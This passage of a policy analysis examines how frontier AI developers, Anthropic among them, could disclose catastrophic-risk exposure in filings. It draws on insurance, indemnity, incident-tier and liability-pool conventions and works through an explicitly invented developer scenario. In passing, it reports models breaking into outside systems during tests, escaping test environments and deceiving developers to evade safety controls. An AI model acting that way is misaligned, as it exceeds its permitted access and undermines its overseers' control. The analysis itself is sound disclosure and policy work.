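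Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic is therefore trying to bring about the acceleration described in its risk factors, whereas an oil company doesn't plan its blowouts. An investor who read only the risk factors might picture an accident, even though the hazard comes from the plan working as intended.

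Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but ignores the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. His register of 103 AI risks and harms includes the cases of people in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and doctors whose skills declined because they relied on AI. By his reading, Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills. He wants the company to publish a second document about the risks to the public.

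His description is accurate, but securities law is mostly to blame, because it treats harm to others mainly as a cost to the company. Anthropic has less of an excuse than most companies because it is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' interests with those of the people affected by the company's conduct, and to report periodically on how the company has served those people. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic's reports so far describe effort more than results.

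The three critics are partly judging different passages. Anthropic is specific about what its models have done, guarded about whether they could end humanity, and says almost nothing about how much an accident would cost anyone. The missing cost information is the most serious gap for an investor. Anthropic could narrow it without settling any argument about extinction, because it knows its insurance limits, its deductibles and the number of tests in which a model escaped.

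## Which conventions an AI developer could adopt

Every convention in the older industries' filings depends on an institution, such as a statute, an insurance market or an accounting standard, and an AI developer can adopt the convention only if that institution also exists for AI. Constellation can report its $3.5 billion share of the nuclear pool because Congress created the pool. Anthropic could not publish a figure like that, though it could publish its insurance limits and its number of safety tests at any time.

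| Convention | What it rests on | Does AI have it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance layers in dollars | Insurers that sell the cover | Yes, for smaller losses | Usable now |
| Map of who indemnifies whom | Contracts that courts enforce | Yes, but mostly untested | Usable now |
| Table of safety incidents | A shared definition and a duty to report | Partly, under state laws | Usable now, but not comparable between companies |
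| Range of possible loss after an event | Accounting standards | Yes | Usable now |
| Legal cap | A statute | No | Usable after a new law |
| Shared pool with retrospective premiums | A law that makes every member pay | No | Usable after a new law |
| Worst case defined by a regulator | A regulator with a method | No | Unsuitable as a maximum; a standard scenario would need new rules |

### What the state AI laws already provide

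Three US states have passed safety laws for frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The governor of Illinois signed a third law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three apply to companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and most of the duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

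The laws define "catastrophic". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's definition: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. New York and Illinois use the same numbers. In California and New York, investors' losses from a fall in share prices do not count towards the $1 billion.

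A developer could cite some of what these laws produce in its filings:

| Document | Can the public see it? | First due | Use in a filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, with redactions | California: now; New York: 2027; Illinois: 2028 | The developer's danger thresholds |
| Report on each new model | Yes, with redactions | California: now; New York: 2027 | Results of risk assessments, and the role of outside testers |
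| Reports of critical safety incidents | No | California: now; New York and Illinois: 2027 | The developer could publish its own count |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No | California: now; New York and Illinois: 2027 | The developer could describe its findings |
| State's yearly incident report | Totals, without company names | California: 2027; New York: 2028; Illinois: 2029 | Comparison with the industry |
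| Independent audit | Yes, with redactions | Illinois: 2028 | The auditor's findings |

The states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but that only restricts what the public can get from the government. A developer can still tell its investors about the same incident, subject to any secrecy duties under other laws. If the mining results carry over to AI, copying the public documents into an annual report might improve safety, even though anyone could already read them on the developer's website.

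The Illinois audit is the most useful of these documents because the developer doesn't write it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

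An investor would still need to ask what the auditor measured, as with Vale's dam certificates. The auditor's duties include checking that the developer follows its own safety framework, but not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a lenient framework could pass easily. The audit also doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in a separate part of the law.

All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban extends beyond the documents these laws require, so a sentence in an annual report could break both state law and securities law. The fines are small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines of up to $3 million for each repeat violation but doesn't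 let private investors sue.

### Insurance layers in dollars

A developer could describe its insurance the way Transocean does. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the researcher Cristian Trout lists the policies that matter most for AI developers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance may pay if an AI agent gives wrong information or writes faulty code. General liability insurance may pay if a product that contains the model injures someone. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), insurers have also begun selling liability policies specifically for AI.

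The developer should disclose more than its total insurance coverage, because policies usually also limit the payment for each error. In an example from Trout, a company has a limit of $5 million per claim, and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays at most $5 million for all of them. Investors would need to know the limit for one event, the deductible and the main exclusions. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. These exclusions would apply to several of the most plausible AI catastrophes.

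Even if insurers are willing to cover an AI developer, the coverage available is limited. The largest single policies are in the low billions of dollars, and Trout estimates that a company can combine several to reach $20 billion at most. By that estimate, a developer could insure no more than a fifth of a $100 billion accident.

Defendants in US federal lawsuits generally have to hand over their insurance policies near the start of the case. Victims' lawyers would therefore usually learn a company's insurance limit even if it withheld the figure for fear of telling them how much to demand.

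### A map of who indemnifies whom

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that suppliers of generative AI already include indemnities in their sales contracts. A developer could publish a table of its indemnities, like the one for Transocean's losses, with rows for copyright claims, damage to a customer's systems, damage to outsiders and deliberate misuse.

For each row, the developer should state any dollar limit, which Transocean leaves out. It should also include its cloud providers and other suppliers, because a developer that promises customers unlimited protection may get only limited protection from its suppliers.

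Until courts have ruled on similar contracts, investors should trust a developer's description of who would pay for an accident less than they would trust an insurance policy. BP and Transocean argued for years over whether their indemnity covered gross negligence and fines. An AI dispute could be harder to resolve because a customer may have changed the model's instructions, connected it to other software and ignored a warning. The developer could state which of these actions would release it from its promise to pay.

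### A table of safety incidents

A developer could start with the states' definition of a critical safety incident. It covers harm from a catastrophe, and death or injury after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or the developer loses control of the model. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but not deception during a test meant to provoke it.

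The break-ins to outside systems by four Anthropic models would probably not count as critical safety incidents. They happened during tests, nobody was reported hurt, and Anthropic found no sign that the models were trying to avoid oversight. A developer could have many such break-ins and still truthfully report zero critical safety incidents. Investors who relied on that figure would be making the same mistake as those who judged Transocean by its injury rate.

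The oil industry's tiers for process-safety events offer a better model. An AI version might look like this:

| Tier | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A critical safety incident under state law |
| 2 | A model enters or changes an outside system without permission, or leaves its test environment |
| 3 | A safeguard blocks an attempt to do so |

Alongside each count, the company should give the number of tests or the hours that agents worked, and the previous year's figures. It should also state whether it has changed its definitions or made its tests harder.

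Any developer could publish this table now, but investors couldn't compare two companies that defined the tiers differently. New York might be able to solve this without another statute, because its new AI office can write rules that require developers to publish more information after a critical safety incident. The definition of a critical safety incident would probably have to be widened to cover Tier 2 events.

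The SEC could also require developers to disclose severe AI incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls for mandatory disclosure of these incidents, similar to the SEC's rule on cyberattacks. The existing rule concerns a company's own systems, so a developer whose model broke into someone else's would usually not have to report it.

### A range of possible loss after an event

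This convention already applies to AI developers, since they follow the same accounting standards as other companies. They could make the range easier to check by publishing the inputs, as BP did for its pollution penalty. A developer might disclose how many customers a fault affected, how much each contract lets them claim and whether insurers have accepted the claim. Claims from outsiders would be harder to estimate, because they may not yet know that an AI model caused their loss. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured technical investigation before settling a major claim, which would also help the developer's accountants.

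### A legal cap

No law limits what a US developer might owe after an AI catastrophe, and California's and New York's laws leave liability under other laws unchanged. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for the research organisation RAND, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey explain that developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care. A developer that neglects the industry's leading safety practices may greatly increase its exposure to liability. But courts have decided few relevant cases, and the law varies by state, so developers can't calculate the most they might owe for breaching this duty.

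The most direct proposal for a cap comes from Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Borrowing from nuclear law, it would make developers liable for certain catastrophes, and for events that could easily have become one, under three rules:

- Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.
- Only the developer would be liable, not its customers or suppliers.
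- The law would cap the total and make the developer carry insurance.

Trout argues that a cap reduces safety little if it is well above what the developer could pay, because bankruptcy would limit the payment anyway. He doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful. But after its share sale, Anthropic had roughly $210 billion of cash, before deducting fees and its spending since the end of September. A $200 billion cap might now spare a developer from paying for damage it could afford to cover.

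Illinois legislators considered a much more generous rule. SB 3444 would free developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published certain safety documents (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill, saying the approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026).

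The bill's liability shield would have applied only to critical harms, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A careless developer could therefore have owed the full cost of a $900 million accident and nothing for a $1.1 billion one. Under a cap, what a developer owes stops rising at a set amount but never falls as the damage grows. A state shield might also fail to protect a developer from victims who sue elsewhere, so a cap that investors could rely on would probably have to be federal.

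Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Munis that the bill was "pretty indefensible". His own proposals would raise liability, partly to deal with disasters so large that nobody could pay for them. Courts would add punitive damages after smaller accidents that came close to being much worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, for an expected cost of $1 billion. If one release in ten causes a smaller accident that reaches court, each case would need punitive damages of

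$$\frac{\$1 \text{ billion}}{0.1} = \$10 \text{ billion}$$

for developers to bear that expected cost. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that they could not escape payment by going bankrupt.

Other scholars prefer to limit or ban punitive damages, because they make liability less predictable and therefore harder to insure. Weil's method gives developers a stronger reason to avoid disasters that no insurer can cover, but only if courts can estimate tiny probabilities reasonably well. If a jury put the chance of the $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000, the damages would be $100 billion, but at 1 in 100,000 they would be $1 billion. A filing could therefore describe the rule but not give a useful maximum for the damages.

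### A shared pool

An AI pool would need a law, or at least an agreement that members could not abandon after an accident. Trout and colleagues propose a mutual insurer for frontier developers, modelled on NEIL, the nuclear operators' property insurer. The new insurer would pay for safety research and press members to follow good practice. They also discuss residual liability, under which the rest of the industry would compensate victims once the responsible developer had run out of money.

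Developers could form a mutual voluntarily, but Trout thinks this is unlikely. A company that stays out still benefits from the others' safety research, and founders who underestimate the danger won't want to pay premiums. The 2025 article therefore recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, which developers would not be allowed to meet through a captive, an insurer that covers only its owner. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are more sceptical of relying on insurers. They argue from the example of cyber insurance that liability and insurance can improve AI safety only to a limited extent.

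Dividing the bill for an accident fairly among AI developers would be difficult. Companies in the nuclear pool pay by the reactor, so a company that owns one of the 95 reactors pays about one percent of the bill, while Constellation pays about 22 percent. If eight AI developers equally split a $15.8 billion pool, the same size as the nuclear one, each would owe almost $2 billion. A large developer could afford that, but a smaller one might go bankrupt because of a competitor's accident.

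New York and Illinois will keep registers of large frontier developers and divide the cost of supervision among them. A future law could use such a register to list the pool's members. Legislators would also have to decide which accidents qualify. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity needs.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the industry. Investors who buy them receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The interest rate would also give shareholders a rough market estimate of the disaster's probability, which no company has put in a filing. The estimate would be poor unless outsiders could inspect the models properly. These bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance, according to Trout and colleagues.

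### A worst case defined by a regulator

The EPA can define a worst case for a chemical tank because the tank holds a known amount of gas, but an AI model has no comparable physical limit. The state laws set a minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so a $2 billion accident and the end of civilisation both count as catastrophic. Developers also choose their own thresholds for dangerous abilities.

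A regulator could instead set a standard scenario, much as bank supervisors test every bank against the same hypothetical recession. One scenario might be a fault that puts the same security weakness into every customer's software. Each developer would estimate the cost under common rules, so investors could compare the estimates. Trout and colleagues urge insurance supervisors in the US and Britain to commission such scenarios, but for insurers, not AI companies' shareholders. Until a regulator acts, a developer can publish its own scenario, provided it doesn't describe that scenario as the worst case.

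### Where the comparison with nuclear power fails

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology have objected that nuclear weapons have physical constraints and central control that AI lacks. In response, the paper compares AI only with civilian power plants. But power plants also differ from AI models in several ways that matter for disclosure.

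Nuclear insurers can draw on about 20,000 years of reactor operation. Suppose instead that five AI developers have each operated for three years without a catastrophe, which gives 15 years of experience. Even if the yearly chance at each developer were 18 percent, a clean record this long would happen about one time in twenty:

$$(1 - 0.18)^{15} \approx 0.05.$$

The record therefore rules out almost nothing, and it goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues write that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year.

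The correlated losses that worry insurers would also strain a pool. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to the same paper. After a serious fault in one company's models, regulators might restrict the other two, and members of the pool could lose much of their revenue just when they had to pay for the accident. Nuclear operators face a milder form of this problem, as the shutdown of Japan's reactors after Fukushima showed.

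Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy it, whereas a reactor stays where its owner built it. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, much as regulators could ground every Boeing 737 MAX, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once the public has downloaded its weights. Users may have removed the model's safeguards, and the original developer may be too small to contribute much to a pool for compensating victims. If the law made only the developer liable, people harmed by such a model could receive nothing.

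Deliberate misuse is central to AI risk but not to most industrial accidents. Insurers prefer losses that are accidental and have a clear cause, time and place. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, courts must divide the blame between the criminal, the developer and perhaps the hospital's security staff. If the attacker works for a foreign government, a war exclusion may eliminate coverage altogether.

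No insurer could compensate anyone for human extinction, and a liability cap, an insurance pool or a range of possible loss would be meaningless. In a filing, a company can at most acknowledge the danger, describe its safeguards and state that its financial figures exclude this risk.

Trout replies that smaller catastrophes remain insurable, and that preventing them should also reduce the risk of extinction if the two have similar causes. This is partly convincing. Monitoring that catches a model breaking into a bank might also catch one trying to escape its developer's control, but a better defence against ordinary criminals may not help against a model with harmful aims. The reply is stronger for disclosure, because a company can describe a $5 billion cyberattack in dollars even if it can describe extinction only in words.

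The older conventions are most useful for losses between about $1 billion, where the states' definition begins, and $20 billion, the most that Trout thinks one company could insure. For larger losses, a developer could still disclose how much it could pay from its own money.

### A $20 billion cyber incident at an invented developer

Larkfield AI is an invented company, and every figure about it here is invented. A fault in its coding agent puts the same weakness into 500 business customers' systems. Criminals find it and attack all of them over one weekend. Assume the following:

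- The attack costs $20 billion. Customers lose $12 billion and outsiders, such as the customers' own clients, lose $8 billion.
- Contracts limit each customer's claim for its own losses to a year's fees, which average $3 million.
- Larkfield has promised to pay outsiders' claims against its customers, with no dollar limit, unless the customer ignored a security warning. Customers who ignored one must pay a quarter of the outsiders' claims themselves.
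- Larkfield pays the first $500 million of its liability, and insurers pay the next $1.5 billion. The policies exclude attacks by or for a government.
- Larkfield has $10 billion of cash, but needs $5 billion of it for computing contracts.

Larkfield therefore owes

$$500 \times \$3 \text{ million} + 0.75 \times \$8 \text{ billion} = \$7.5 \text{ billion.}$$

The table follows the money in three cases. It leaves out legal fees, fines, lost business and the customers' own insurance.

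| Who should pay ($ billion, all invented) | Contracts and insurance hold | Insurers refuse because a government was behind the attack | Court rejects the contract limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 12.5 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| Insurers | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Larkfield | 6.0 | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| Total | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Larkfield's shortfall after using its $5 billion of free cash | 1.0 | 2.5 | 11.5 |

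In the first case, customers bear most of the loss, and Larkfield could probably borrow the missing $1 billion. In the third, it would probably go bankrupt, and some victims would not receive what it owed them. The contract limit matters far more to Larkfield's survival than the insurance, although a prospectus might discuss insurance for several pages without mentioning the limit.

Larkfield could disclose this before any accident in one paragraph. The company and all the figures are again invented:

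> A fault in Larkfield's coding agent could expose many customers to attack at once. In 2026, Larkfield's models entered outside systems without permission in 3 of about 40,000 security tests, compared with 5 of 30,000 in 2025. In a modelled attack that causes $20 billion of losses, Larkfield would expect to owe about $7.5 billion, mainly because its promise to pay outsiders' claims against customers has no dollar limit. Insurers would pay at most $1.5 billion for one event, after Larkfield had paid the first $500 million, and nothing for an attack by or for a government. Larkfield would have to pay the other $6 billion itself, but has only $5 billion of cash that it does not need for computing contracts. If a court refused to enforce the limits on customers' own claims, Larkfield could owe $18 billion and might not survive. No law caps its liability, and no industry fund would share the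 cost. Larkfield cannot reliably estimate the probability of this scenario, which is neither a forecast nor a worst case. Lost business could add substantially to the cost. These figures exclude harms that no payment could compensate for, including human extinction.

The paragraph uses three of the conventions available now, and investors can replace its assumptions with their own. For example, an investor who expects outsiders to lose $16 billion instead of $8 billion can work out that Larkfield would owe $13.5 billion. The fourth convention, the range of possible loss, would apply only after an attack.

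Larkfield's lawyers might object that a real accident will not match the scenario, and that investors will sue over the difference. The risk of a lawsuit is greatest in a prospectus for an initial public offering, where the safe harbor for forecasts doesn't apply. Larkfield could reduce that risk by stating its assumptions, keeping its calculations and updating the paragraph when its contracts or insurance change. Length is a weak objection, because the Larkfield paragraph has fewer than 300 words and Chakravorti counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus.

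A new law could change these figures by requiring Larkfield and seven other developers to share equally whatever any one of them owed above $2 billion. In the first case, Larkfield would pay its $500 million deductible and an eighth of the remaining $5.5 billion, about $1.2 billion in total instead of $6 billion. Each of the other seven would pay almost $700 million for a fault in a product it had not made, and would have to warn its own investors about that possibility.
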